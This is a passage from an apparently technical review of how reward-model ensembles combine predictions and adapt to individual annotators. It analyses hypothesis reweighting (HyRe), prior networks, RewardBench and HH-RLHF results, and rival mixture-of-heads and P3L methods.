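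All three members are unsure about item 5, but on every other item one member is certain of yes and another is certain of no. Averaging removes this difference, so the ensemble appears equally uncertain about every item.

A measure called BALD distinguishes these situations. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the members' average entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty, and for a yes/no question it is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the prediction is certain. On item 5, both the average and the members have an entropy of 1 bit, so the difference is 0. On item 1, the average prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, but the members' entropies are 0, 0 and 1, which average to a third of a bit, so the difference is two-thirds of a bit.

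BALD still gives items 1 to 4 the same score, although B opposes A on the first two and C opposes A on the next two. A developer can see this difference only by tracking which member made each prediction. Suppose a person answers yes, no, yes and no to these four items. Member A matches all four answers, but the average predicts 50% each time, so it does no better than a coin toss.

### Averaging probabilities, averaging rewards and taking votes

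With reward models, the result also depends on what the developer averages. Suppose one member of an ensemble scores reply A 5 points above reply B, and the other two score A 1 point below B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these gaps correspond to probabilities of 99%, 27% and 27% that a person picks A.

| Method | Result | Reply chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average the rewards | A leads by 1 point, a probability of 73% | A |
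| Average the probabilities | 51% for A | A, barely |
| Take a vote | 1 of 3 for A | B |

Averaging rewards lets one member with an extreme score outweigh two with mild ones. Averaging probabilities limits this effect, as does pooling annotators' labels, and voting ignores the size of reward gaps. A large reward gap doesn't necessarily reflect a strong preference, because training may give one member rewards on twice the scale of the others, which doubles its influence on the average.

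Wood and colleagues show that each loss has a matching way to combine predictions. It is the single prediction with the lowest average loss when measured against all the members:

- For squared loss, it is the ordinary mean.
- For absolute error, it is the median.
- For log loss, it is the normalised geometric mean of the probabilities, which is the same as averaging their log-odds.
- For accuracy, where each answer is simply right or wrong, it is the majority vote.

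In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a choice are the reward gap, so averaging rewards is the rule that matches log loss. A formula like Krogh and Vedelsby's then holds for log loss too. In the example, when someone picks A, the members' mean log loss is 0.88, and the log loss with averaged rewards is 0.31. When someone picks B, the mean is 1.88, and the loss with averaged rewards is 1.31. Averaging reduces the loss by the same amount in both cases, as it did with squared error, but the loss is still much higher for the person who picks B.

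Agreement with a held-out annotator is measured by accuracy, which behaves differently from squared error. Wood and colleagues prove that, whatever the combining rule, the effect of diversity on accuracy depends on the correct label. For a person who agrees with the two members that vote for B, a randomly chosen member is wrong one time in three, and the majority vote is right. For a person who prefers A, a random member is wrong two times in three, and the vote is wrong. Compared with choosing a member at random, voting therefore helps people on the majority side and hurts those on the minority side, whereas under squared error averaging helped the minority too. Rounding an average to yes or no can have the same effect as voting.

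The choice between averaging and voting sometimes makes little difference to accuracy. When Lee and colleagues compared ways to combine an ensemble's predictions, averaging log-odds gave an accuracy of 83.4% and majority voting gave 83.7%. The two methods can differ only where members split, and members presumably favoured the same answer on most items. A developer can also show the split by reporting the share of members that vote for each reply, as in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*.

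### Disagreement among members and disagreement among people

Reward models can disagree even when they are trained on identical data, so a split among ensemble members may not reflect a split among people. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained a two-billion-parameter reward model on about 50,000 preference pairs. They then froze the main network and trained ten heads on top of it with the same data and settings. On RewardBench, the ten scores for a single reply typically had a variance of more than 3.8, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. A 2-point gap between two replies corresponds to an 88% chance that a person picks the higher-scoring one. The heads also disagreed about the gap between the preferred and rejected replies, so they weren't just adding different constants to the same scores.

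Banerjee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to limited data and randomness in training. Part of it may be left over from random starting weights, since the heads trained for only half a pass through the data. Each head was a single linear layer on a frozen network, so it had no separate local optima to settle into, and longer training would probably have brought the heads closer together.

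An ensemble's members can also agree where people don't. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared eight image-recognition models with human labels on two datasets. In FER+, up to ten people named the emotion in each of 3,572 test photographs of faces. In CIFAR-10H, 51 people sorted each of 10,000 small pictures into categories such as cat and truck. On 33.5% of the faces and 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H pictures, all eight models agreed while people were divided. On 5.2% of the faces, people agreed while the models split.

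The CIFAR-10H figure probably overstates the problem, because 51 people are much less likely to be unanimous than eight models. If each person mislabelled 2% of the pictures at random, only 36% of pictures would have a unanimous label, which is almost exactly what Singh and Pakrashi observed. Random mistakes can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because people tended to confuse similar categories, such as deer and horses. The models were also trained on one hard label per picture, so their training data didn't include people's disagreements.

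Disagreement among the models partly tracked disagreement among people. On FER+, the models split on 54% of the faces that divided people and 19% of the faces on which people agreed. A developer could use these splits to decide which items to show to more annotators, but would miss nearly half of the contested faces. The uncertainty of single models was also a weak guide to human disagreement, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.55, and measures based on differences between models were only modestly better.

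Even a perfect correlation would not show whether most members predict the label that most people chose. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that a predicted share of 80% has the same variance as a true share of 20%, since 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in both cases. An ensemble could therefore split on the same items as people, and by the same amount, while most of its members predict the label that only a minority of people chose.

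## Does a more diverse ensemble match a held-out labeller better in a controlled test?

Nobody knows the exact rule behind a real annotator's labels, so it is hard to tell whether an ensemble member has learned it. Simulated labellers avoid this problem because the researchers write their rules. Lee and colleagues used them to test whether an ensemble trained on pooled, conflicting labels contains a good match for a labeller who contributed none of those labels.

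*Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* came out in December 2024, and a revised version, with "Inference-Time" in the title, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The first abstract describes each head as a function "consistent with the training data", while the revised one describes heads that capture "different valid interpretations" of it. The new wording fits this experiment better, because no function can be consistent with labels that contradict each other. It is also a stronger claim, since it suggests that a head represents a view a person might hold.

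### The experiment

Each item is a point with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, so all the items lie in a square. Each labeller has two weights, w₁ and w₂, which follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The labeller says yes to a point if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0

The coordinates could stand for how detailed and how informal a reply is, and the weights for how much a labeller likes or dislikes each quality. A labeller with weights of 1 and −0.5 says yes whenever x₂ is less than twice x₁, which is true of 75% of the square. A labeller with weights of −1 and 0.5 gives the opposite answer for every point. The labellers make no mistakes and no item is ambiguous, so all the disagreement comes from their different standards.

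Lee and colleagues pooled the labels of many such labellers and trained ensembles of varying diversity on the result. For each ensemble, they measured maximum agreement with a held-out labeller, meaning the agreement of the best-matching member. They don't report how many labellers supplied the training labels, how many points each one labelled, or how many held-out labellers they tested. They presumably used their default of 100 members, each with a single hidden layer of 128 units.

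### How prior networks make members differ

Lee and colleagues control diversity with prior networks, the random networks that training never changes. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the idea for agents that have to explore unfamiliar situations. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) writes the output of member k as

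f_k(x) = g_k(x) + α p_k(x)

where g_k is the trainable part, p_k is the prior network and α is the prior scale.

Suppose 70% of annotators say yes to a training item, so the best output is 0.85 in log-odds. One member's prior network outputs 2 for this item and another's outputs −1. To reach 0.85, their trainable parts have to output −1.15 and 1.85 if the prior scale is 1, or −19.15 and 10.85 if it is 10. Osband and colleagues expect the members to agree on such an item if they have enough capacity and training. On an item unlike anything in the training data, the trainable parts haven't been trained to cancel the prior networks, so the members' answers differ, and the difference tends to grow with the scale.

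Prior networks are especially useful when heads share one large network, because Lee and colleagues expect such heads to become too similar without them. Another option is repulsion, which penalizes members for making similar predictions. In Lee and colleagues' early experiments, this often made members diverse but inaccurate, because the penalty could outweigh the labels.

The best evidence on what prior networks contribute comes from *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022), which compared ensembles with and without them on simulated classification problems and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Prior networks made little difference to predictions about single items but clearly improved joint predictions, which cover several items at once. Joint predictions capture whether the members that predict yes for one item also tend to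 predict yes for another. A developer needs this information to infer a person's other answers from a few labels. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), which Lee and colleagues cite as a source for their prior networks, also focuses on joint predictions.

In one CIFAR-10 test with contradictory labels, Dwaracherla and colleagues relabelled a quarter of the images in five categories, giving each a random label from the other five. An ensemble of ten members did about as well with prior networks as without them, but giving each member a different random sample of the data helped. The false labels were random errors, not the consistent views of particular people, so the test only loosely resembles conflict between annotators. Still, it suggests that prior networks don't always produce useful variety when labels contradict one another.

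### What Lee and colleagues found

The ensemble's average matched the average labeller, but individual members had distinct boundaries between yes and no, which became sharper as the prior scale increased. Maximum agreement with a held-out labeller also rose with diversity, though the text reports this as a trend, without percentages.

A member with a sharp boundary is confident on both sides of it, but the boundary may still be in the wrong place. If a member outputs log-odds of 0.5 for a point, its probability of yes is 62%. Multiplying all its outputs by ten raises that probability to 99% but doesn't move the boundary, because the log-odds there are zero. A higher prior scale could therefore sharpen boundaries without bringing them closer to a labeller's.

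Lee and colleagues also say that the ensemble adapts quickly to new boundaries and outperforms single models. Single models are very easy to outperform in this test because of a symmetry in how the labellers are generated.

### The average labeller in this experiment

The calculations from here on are not in Lee and colleagues' paper. Those about the square assume that the points are spread evenly over it.

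Each pair of weights is as likely as the pair with both signs reversed, and a labeller with the reversed weights gives the opposite answer to every point. In an infinite population, exactly half the labellers therefore say yes to each point. The average labeller answers "50% yes" every time, so matching it requires no information about the points. The revised paper's caption calls this average the "consensus", although the labellers are evenly split on every point.

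With a limited number of labellers, the shares vary by chance, typically deviating from 50% by about 16 percentage points with 10 labellers and 5 points with 100. The average labeller in the actual experiment may therefore have had a visible pattern, which the ensemble's average could reproduce. But this pattern would reflect which labellers happened to be in the training set, so it would not help predict a new labeller's labels.

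The same symmetry limits every model that has no information about the new labeller. If a model agrees with one labeller on 80% of points, it agrees with the opposite labeller on 20%, so any fixed set of answers averages exactly 50% agreement across all possible new labellers. No single model trained on pooled labels can beat this average, regardless of its size or how much data it has. An ensemble that adapts to even one label from the new person has an advantage over any fixed model.

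Unlike the labellers in this experiment, real annotators agree on many items, so a pooled model of their labels can predict a new person's labels better than chance. The experiment therefore makes averaging look worse than it usually is.

The square also makes many labellers very easy to match, because half of them give every point the same label. Each labeller's boundary is a straight line through the corner where both coordinates are zero. When both weights have the same sign, the line misses the rest of the square, so the labeller says yes to everything if the weights are positive and no if they are negative. Each case covers a quarter of labellers.

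### High maximum agreement without learning

Half of the labellers give one answer to the whole square. An ensemble with one member that always outputs yes and another that always outputs no contains a perfect match for each of them.

For the other half, the boundary leaves the corner at an angle a, and all angles between 0° and 90° are equally likely. Up to 45°, the smaller part of the square is a triangle with an area of (tan a)/2. Above 45°, the picture is the same with the coordinates swapped. The better of the two members is wrong only on the smaller part. The average of tan a between 0° and 45° is

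(4/π) × ln √2 ≈ 0.441

so the smaller part covers 22% of the square on average, and the better member agrees with these labellers on 78% of points. Across all labellers, the expected maximum agreement is

½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − (ln 2)/π) = 1 − (ln 2)/(2π) ≈ 0.89

A rough check with five evenly spaced angles also gives an average of 22%. At 4.5°, 13.5°, 22.5°, 31.5° and 40.5°, the smaller parts are 3.9%, 12.0%, 20.7%, 30.6% and 42.7% of the square.

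So two members that ignore the item, one always answering yes and the other always no, reach a maximum agreement of 89%. Adding the rule "yes if x₁ is greater than x₂" and its opposite raises this to 94%. A maximum agreement of 85% would therefore be worse than the two constant answers achieve, though it might look impressive without this baseline.

Many random rules do better still. A labeller's two weights define a direction, and every direction is equally likely. If two labellers' directions differ by an angle of δ radians, they disagree on a share δ/π of points on average. Labellers with opposite directions, for example, differ by π and disagree about everything. Now draw K ensemble members at random from the same distribution as the labellers. The expected angle between a new labeller and the nearest member is π/(K + 1), so the expected agreement with that member is

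1 − 1/(K + 1)

This gives 50% for one member, 91% for ten and 99% for a hundred, even though none of these members has learned from any labels. These are minimum figures, because the best-matching member may do slightly better than the nearest one.

Lee and colleagues' prior networks have a hidden layer and can produce curved boundaries, so we can't use these figures to predict what their ensemble scored. But the figures show that random variety can bring maximum agreement close to 100% when items have only two coordinates. Maximum agreement almost inevitably rises somewhat with diversity, because identical members average 50% agreement with a new labeller and adding a different member can never lower the maximum.

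Random differences between members aren't enough to produce a high maximum agreement. If 100 members each tossed a coin for every point, the luckiest would agree with a given labeller on only about 54% of 1,000 test points. A high maximum agreement therefore indicates that members differ in broad, coherent ways across the square, which is useful for adaptation, but not that they learned those differences from people. Running the same test on untrained prior networks would help show how much training contributed, but Lee and colleagues don't describe such a comparison.

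### Four ways to score a match

A developer without the held-out labeller's answers can't identify the best member, but could use the uniform average, pick a member at random, or ask the labeller for a few labels and pick a member that fits them. The table shows the expected agreement in each case for the two constant members and for 100 random rules of the kind the labellers use.

| Prediction | Always yes and always no | 100 random rules |
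| --- | --- | --- |
| Best member, found with all the answers | 89% | at least 99% |
| Uniform average, rounded to yes or no | 50% | 50% |
| Random member | 50% | 50% |
| Random member among those that fit one label | 85% | 77% |

For the two constant members, the average is exactly one half at every point, so rounding it amounts to tossing a coin.

The last row follows from how often a labeller gives two points the same label. If the points are an angle of d radians apart, as seen from the corner, the probability of this is c = 1 − d/π, which averages 85% over random pairs of points. With the two constant members, a single label of "yes" selects the member that always outputs "yes", which agrees with the labeller on 85% of other points on average.

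Of 100 random rules, about 50 remain candidates after one label. Each candidate, like the labeller, gives the second point the same answer as the first with probability c. A candidate and the labeller therefore agree on the second point with probability c² + (1 − c)², which averages 77%.

If the developer has one label and picks a matching member at random, the 100 rules are therefore a worse choice than the two constants, even though their best member is much better. Averaging the roughly 50 matching rules instead of picking one brings the match back to about 85%, because their rounded average gives the labelled answer almost everywhere. Averaging is also closer to the reweighting that Lee and colleagues propose, which combines members. With enough labels, the 100 rules would overtake the two constants, which can never exceed 89%.

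Lee and colleagues' finding about diversity applies to the first row of the table, while a user of an adapted system would experience something like the last row. More diversity can raise the best possible match but also make it harder to find, because a few labels have to rule out more alternatives. Lee and colleagues also say that their ensemble adapts quickly from labels, but they don't state in the text how many labels this took in the square or how accurate the result was.

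### Are the sharp members recovered annotators?

Lee and colleagues hypothesised that diverse ensembles can learn sharp decision boundaries from a population's pooled labels. Like the labellers, and unlike the average, the members have sharp boundaries. If a member's boundary is also close to a particular labeller's, the member can stand in for that person, however that boundary arose.

But the training loss penalises members for copying one labeller where the labellers disagree. At a point where the labels split evenly, a prediction of 50% has an average log loss of 0.69. A member that follows one labeller with 90% confidence has a loss of 1.20, and with 99% confidence the loss is 2.31. Every member trains on the same pool, so training pushes them all towards 50% at that point. The pool also doesn't record which labels came from the same person, so a member has no direct way to learn one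 labeller's rule.

The sharp boundaries therefore probably come from whatever the trainable parts failed to cancel in the prior networks. That would explain why the boundaries sharpen as the prior scale rises, since a small network then has more to cancel. The members may also have fitted chance patterns in a small training set. It is hard to tell how much each effect contributed without knowing the number of labellers and points.

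A coin example from Osband and colleagues shows why an ensemble of this kind is an odd model of a population. After 100 heads and 100 tails, a reasonable estimate of the chance of heads is 50%, plus or minus about 3.5 percentage points. More tosses narrow this range, but each toss still lands either heads or tails. Prior networks are designed to represent this uncertainty about the estimate, and Osband and colleagues count it as an advantage that their ensemble starts out diverse and becomes less so as data accumulate.

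In the square, the yes share corresponds to the coin's bias and the labellers to the tosses. If the developer collected more labels from the same people, a well-trained ensemble should become more certain that the share is 50%, and its members should become more alike, even though the people would be as divided as before. Diversity among members would then depend on a shortage of data, limited training or a prior scale too large for the trainable parts to overcome, none of which reflects how much people disagree.

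Lee and colleagues reasonably reply that reweighting works when the ensemble's range of behaviour includes what the new person wants, which depends on the number of members and the prior scale. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a useful boundary came from an annotator or a random number generator. They acknowledge that they have no general guarantee against members collapsing into the same function, in which case reweighting would achieve nothing.

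Covering the range of labellers is easy in the square because they differ in only one respect, the direction of their weights. It gets much harder with more dimensions. If each labeller had 100 independent weights instead of two, and items were spread evenly in all directions, the best of 100 random rules would typically be about 75° away from a new labeller's and would agree with it on only 58% of items, compared with 99% in two dimensions. The ensemble would then help only if training or the shared network limited the differences between its members to the few ways in which people's preferences vary.

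## Does the result carry over to large reward models?

Lee and colleagues tested reweighting on reward models with two and eight billion parameters, where preferences can vary in many more ways than in the square. They also measured how much of the best head's advantage a developer can get from a few labels.

*Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* took reward models that others had already trained, attached 100 heads to each, and trained for 5,000 steps on UltraFeedback, a collection of preference pairs. GPT-4 judged the pairs, so the heads didn't learn from many people with conflicting tastes.

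### How hypothesis reweighting works

Hypothesis reweighting, or HyRe, is a rule for setting the heads' weights. The developer takes a few labelled pairs from the target, which can be a person or a type of task, and counts how many each head gets wrong. A head with E_k errors gets the weight

w_k = exp(−E_k) / (sum of exp(−E_j) over all heads j)

The ensemble's prediction is then the weighted average of the heads' predictions. With no labels, this is the uniform average.

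Suppose three heads make 0, 2 and 4 errors. The exponentials of the negated error counts are 1, 0.135 and 0.018, which add up to 1.154, so the weights are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Each extra error multiplies a head's weight relative to the others by about 0.37.

Lee and colleagues interpret this rule as a generalised form of Bayesian inference that starts with equal belief in every head and updates on errors. Conventional Bayesian inference gives the same weights if we assume that even the right head for a person disagrees with 27% of that person's labels, because 0.27/0.73 is about 0.37. The rule is therefore cautious and never eliminates a head after one error.

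Counting errors discards each head's confidence, but Lee and colleagues report that with log loss, a few extreme items often dominate the weights. Suppose head A gives the right answer a probability of 90% on nine labelled pairs and 0.1% on a tenth. Head B gives the right answer 55% on six pairs and 45% on four. A's log losses add up to 7.9 and B's to 6.8, so log loss would give B about three times A's weight because of one pair. A made one error and B made four, so error counts would give A about twenty times B's weight. This matters for reward models because their heads may score replies on different scales.

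Keeping several heads also helps. Dividing the error counts by 0.01 before calculating the weights leaves only the heads with the fewest errors. On ten subsets of RewardBench, that version scored 92.9% with either one label or 20, while the standard version rose from 92.7% to 93.7%. A head can make the fewest errors on 20 pairs by luck, and the standard version still gives weight to heads that made slightly more.

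### Results on RewardBench

RewardBench contains pairs of replies, one of which counts as correct, sorted into 27 subsets such as coding problems and requests that a chatbot should refuse. Lee and colleagues treated each subset as a separate target and drew the labels from it. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the middle column recalculated from their category scores.

| | 2B, overall score as reported | 2B, mean of four categories | 8B, overall score as reported |
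| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original reward model | 88.4 | 88.4 | 94.0 |
| Uniform average of heads | 87.1 | 86.7 | 94.0 |
| Reweighted, 1 label | 86.5 | 85.4 | 94.3 |
| Reweighted, 5 labels | 88.5 | 87.7 | 94.7 |
| Reweighted, 10 labels | 89.7 | 89.3 | 95.0 |
| Best head | 91.8 | 91.9 | 96.4 |

At two billion parameters, averaging 100 heads gave a worse reward model than the original, and reweighting the heads with a single label made it worse still. One label can hurt because the labelled pair may be unrepresentative. If only 15 of 100 heads match the label, their share of the total weight rises from 15% to 32%, although they may be wrong about most other pairs. Lee and colleagues write that HyRe improves on existing models with as few as one to five labels per target. One label is enough at eight billion parameters, but it was not enough in this test.

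At the smaller size, the effect of five labels depends on how one calculates the overall score. RewardBench groups its subsets into chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The original two-billion-parameter model's overall score is the plain mean of its four category scores, but the ensemble's reported overall scores are not. Using the plain mean for both puts the five-label ensemble 0.7 points below the original model instead of 0.1 above, and reduces the ten-label ensemble's gain from 1.3 points to 0.9. The larger model gains about one point from ten labels on either calculation.

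The gains were also uneven. With ten labels, the smaller ensemble beat the original model by 3.4 points on chat and 2.3 on reasoning, but scored 2.5 points lower on hard chat, where the better reply is less obvious.

In the reported scores, ten labels closed about half of the gap between the uniform average and the best head. That gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers used the test answers to choose the best head for each subset. If 100 heads were all 90% accurate and made independent errors, the luckiest would score about 97% on 100 pairs. Real heads share many errors, so luck matters less than in this example, but part of the best head's lead would disappear on new pairs.

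A mixture of heads can also beat the best single head. The best possible weights, chosen using the test answers, gave 93.1% at two billion parameters and 97.2% at eight billion. (An early version of the paper presented the 93.1% as the best head's score.) Maximum agreement considers one head at a time, so it can understate what an ensemble could achieve for a target.

The leaderboard comparisons are now out of date. With ten labels, the smaller ensemble scored 3 points higher than the August 2024 version of GPT-4, which had received no labels from the subsets. A reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 95.1% in the same comparison, slightly higher than the larger ensemble.

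### Averaging beats a typical head but not the best one

Lee and colleagues also used RewardBench for the comparison in which averaging log-odds scored 83.4%. A single model scored only 59.0% there, and guessing would score 50%. It was presumably one of the heads, since the original reward models scored at least 84.5%.

Averaging can thus add 24 points to a typical head's score and still score below the best head. Reweighting keeps much of the benefit of averaging but gives less weight to heads that match the target poorly. In the same comparison, reweighting scored 83.9% with one label, 86.3% with ten and 87.7% with 40. An earlier method, which finds the weights by convex optimisation, reached 84.5% with 40 labels.

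The single model's low accuracy also casts doubt on the description of heads as different valid interpretations of the training data. A head that is wrong about 41% of pairs with widely accepted answers is mostly just inaccurate. In a related test, the gap between the most and least accurate heads averaged 73 percentage points per subset. It was 100 points on the subset of offensive requests, where one head always preferred the refusal and another never did. Random prior networks may well have produced the head that never did, but it is hard to see that head as a reasonable reading of the data. But the average head in that ensemble agreed with the ensemble's prediction on 81% of pairs, so most heads there probably had an accuracy well above 59%.

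### The number of heads and their diversity

To see how many heads an ensemble needs, Lee and colleagues drew random subsets from 100 trained heads and tested them on RewardBench:

| Heads | Uniform average | Reweighted, 20 labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 91.1% | 92.1% |
| 25 | 92.2% | 93.0% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 93.4% |
| 100 | 92.4% | 93.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 25 heads. Reweighting added about one point at every size, so a larger ensemble helped mainly by improving the average that reweighting starts from.

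They also calculated the effective number of heads after 20 labels, which is the exponential of the entropy of the weights. It is 100 when all heads have equal weight and 1 when a single head has all the weight. It averaged 43, so the adapted model was still an average over dozens of heads rather than a single head used to represent the target. It was 76 for C++ programming problems and 22 for a set of pairs written to mislead a judge.

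The weights were more concentrated in subsets where the heads disagreed more. This is partly automatic, since heads that give the same answers make the same errors and keep equal weights. The result confirms that HyRe needs disagreement to work, but doesn't show that more disagreement makes it more accurate. Testing that would require training reward models with different prior scales, as in the square, but these ablations varied only the number of heads and the sharpness of the weights.

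Lee and colleagues give no figures for the early experiments that led them to prefer prior networks to repulsion, so those experiments are weak evidence against repulsion in general.

Choosing which pairs to label made little difference. The uniform average had an accuracy of 84.4%. Adding one label raised this to 85.3% if the pair was chosen at random, but lowered it slightly if the pair was the one the ensemble was most uncertain about. After 40 labels, accuracy was 89.8% with uncertain pairs and 88.8% with random ones.

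### When the target is out of range

HyRe's weights are never negative and add up to one, so the ensemble's reward gap always lies between the smallest and largest gaps among its heads. If every head scores reply A above reply B, no set of weights can make the ensemble score B above A. Even when the target is within that range, labels help only if some heads fit it better than others.

Outside preference data, Lee and colleagues tried five datasets from WILDS, a benchmark in which the test data differ from the training data. On tissue images from a new hospital, reweighting raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.2%, though results varied by several points between runs. It beat fine-tuning with four or eight labels, and fine-tuning overtook it as labels accumulated. On the other four datasets, reweighting had no effect:

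| Dataset | Measure | Uniform average | Reweighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Accuracy for the worst group | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | Accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Accuracy for the worst region | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | Macro F1 | 30.9 | 31.0 |

Lee and colleagues suggest that these shifts were too similar to the training data for particular heads to do better than others. The heads may instead have shared the same weaknesses. In either case, giving some heads more weight than others would not help.

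The Amazon test comes closest to answering the question about held-out annotators, because its test reviewers wrote none of the training reviews. But the labels for adaptation apparently came from the test data as a whole. If so, the weights were adapted to new reviewers in general, and the test didn't measure adaptation to one person.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

HH-RLHF provides a harder test with human labels, because its two halves reward conflicting qualities. Lee and colleagues adapted the ensemble to each half and measured accuracy on both:

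| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original reward model | 68.0% | 52.2% |
| Uniform average of heads | 66.3% | 50.9% |
| Reweighted for helpfulness | 68.4% | 51.2% |
| Reweighted for harmlessness | 64.2% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on helpfulness | 73.0% | 32.6% |
| Fine-tuned on harmlessness | 32.1% | 73.3% |

An early version of this table has the labels of the two reweighted rows swapped. That is almost certainly a mistake, because if those labels were right, adapting to either quality would have helped mainly the other one.

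Lee and colleagues write that adapting to one half retains or slightly improves performance on the other. This is true of adapting to helpfulness, but adapting to harmlessness lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 2.1 points. Some loss is expected when the labels conflict, and fine-tuning caused a much larger loss. But fine-tuning also reached 73% on harmlessness, while reweighting the heads reached only 58%, not far above chance, so reweighting moved the model only a small part of the way from one set of standards to the other.

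### How far are the targets people?

None of these targets is an individual person. RewardBench's subsets are types of task, and most have answers that people broadly agree on. A reward model that adapts to C++ problems gets better at judging C++, which is little evidence of whether it could adapt to a person who likes short replies. HH-RLHF pools many people's labels under each set of instructions.

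Lee and colleagues also used ten targets from PERSONA, a dataset of 1,000 invented people with 200 preference pairs each. The ten include a retired paediatrician and a one-year-old boy. The boy has no opinion about chatbot replies, so his recorded preferences can only be a guess about what would suit his profile. Another dataset, Elix, scores GPT-4's explanations by how well they suit five levels of education, from elementary school to expert. Simulated targets can show that a method adapts to consistent differences in preference, but real people may be less consistent, and their tastes may not follow from a profile.

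This limitation is common. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates personalised reward models on three widely used benchmarks. Two construct users from dimensions of reply quality, and the third, PersonalLLM, simulates each user with a different combination of existing reward models.

### Training heads to specialise

In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested HyRe on data that resemble the pooled labels in the square more closely. They used HelpSteer2, which has separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. These five qualities take the place of five annotators with different standards. They turned each rating into a preference, left out pairs on which all five agreed, and pooled the rest without recording which quality each preference came from. A long but muddled reply could win on verbosity and lose on coherence, so the same pair could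 appear with opposite labels.

A single reward model trained on this pool averaged 76.3% across the five qualities, while HyRe averaged 73.3% even with 16 labels for each quality. A shortage of labels doesn't fully explain the gap, because the ensemble's best head for each quality averaged 74.4%, still below the single model.

HyRe did better on RPR, a dataset in which the preferred reply depends on a stated criterion such as humour or scientific rigour. The single model averaged 65.9%, HyRe 68.2% and the best heads 76.3%. The ensemble therefore contained heads that matched the criteria much better than the single model did, but HyRe recovered less than a quarter of the difference with 16 labels.

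Shen and colleagues then applied the same reweighting to heads that they had trained differently, and the averages rose to 78.8% on HelpSteer2 and 89.7% on RPR. In HyRe's usual training, every head has to fit every label. In theirs, the heads form a mixture, and a small network called a router sets each head's weight π_k according to the prompt. The loss for each label is

−ln(sum over heads of π_k × P_k)

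where P_k is the probability that head k gives to the reply the annotator chose.

Suppose the labels for a pair split evenly and there are two heads with equal weights. If both heads predict 50%, the average loss is 0.69 under either kind of training. If each head gives a different reply 95%, the average loss under HyRe's training rises to 1.52. The mixture still predicts 50%, so its loss stays at 0.69. Mixture training therefore does not penalize heads for committing to opposite standards.

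Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, pushed heads further apart. They added penalties that encourage the router to rely on few heads for each prompt, to use all the heads across the dataset, and to avoid heads whose reward gaps are correlated. They trained on about 700,000 general preference pairs and then adapted to seven RPR criteria with 50 labels each:

| Method | Accuracy after adaptation | Gain from adaptation |
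| --- | --- | --- |
| HyRe, 20 heads | 49.5% | 6.0 points |
| Mixture without the penalties | 53.5% | 9.6 points |
| Mixture with the penalties | 72.1% | 25.8 points |

HyRe did badly on humour, a target outside the range its heads could reach. After 50 labels it was right on only 32% of pairs, so always preferring the opposite reply would have scored 68%. HyRe can't reverse a head's preferences, though, because its weights can't be negative.

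The penalty on correlated heads is a form of explicit repulsion, and the mixture scored 83.8% on the general data with the penalties and 84.8% without them, so repulsion doesn't have to ruin accuracy. But Wang and colleagues combined three penalties with a router, so the improvement in adaptation isn't due to repulsion alone. Both teams were also promoting rivals to HyRe, and Wang and colleagues gave HyRe 20 heads instead of the usual 100. Even so, their results suggest that how heads come to differ matters more than how much they differ.

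### Preference directions from anonymous feedback

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, October 2026) uses HyRe's weighting idea without an ensemble of random heads. Its method, P3L, learns from people's choices between recordings of a simulated car or robot, and doesn't need a record of who made each choice.

An encoder turns each recording into a list of numbers. For every labelled pair, P3L subtracts the rejected recording's numbers from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis then finds the few directions in which these differences vary most. P3L uses each direction and its opposite as simple reward functions. For example, one direction might reward driving fast and its opposite driving slowly. Including the opposites lets P3L represent reversed preferences, which HyRe couldn't do on RPR.

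A new user labels some pairs, and direction i gets a weight proportional to

exp(average of ln P_i)

where P_i is the probability that the direction gives to the user's choice. HyRe adds up errors, whereas P3L averages log losses, so a single extreme pair does less damage. A probability of 0.1% on one pair in ten roughly halves a direction's weight. Averaging also means that the weights don't become sharper as labels accumulate. If a direction gives every choice 90% and its opposite gives every choice 10%, the ratio between their weights is nine to one after 15 labels and still nine to one after 250.

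Kalra and colleagues tested P3L with simulated users who each care about one objective, such as reaching a particular target or opening a microwave door. The table gives the share of held-out choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Task | Users | Labels per new user | Single reward model | P3L, anonymous | P3L, identities known in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | 3 | 30 | 70.2% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
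| Robot arm | 4 | 60 | 54.7% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Humanoid robot | 5 | 250 | 76.3% | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| Kitchen, two tasks | 2 | 15 | 50.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
| Kitchen, three tasks | 3 | 90 | 53.2% | 82.7% | 84.1% |
| Kitchen, four tasks | 4 | 180 | 55.3% | 72.2% | 78.4% |

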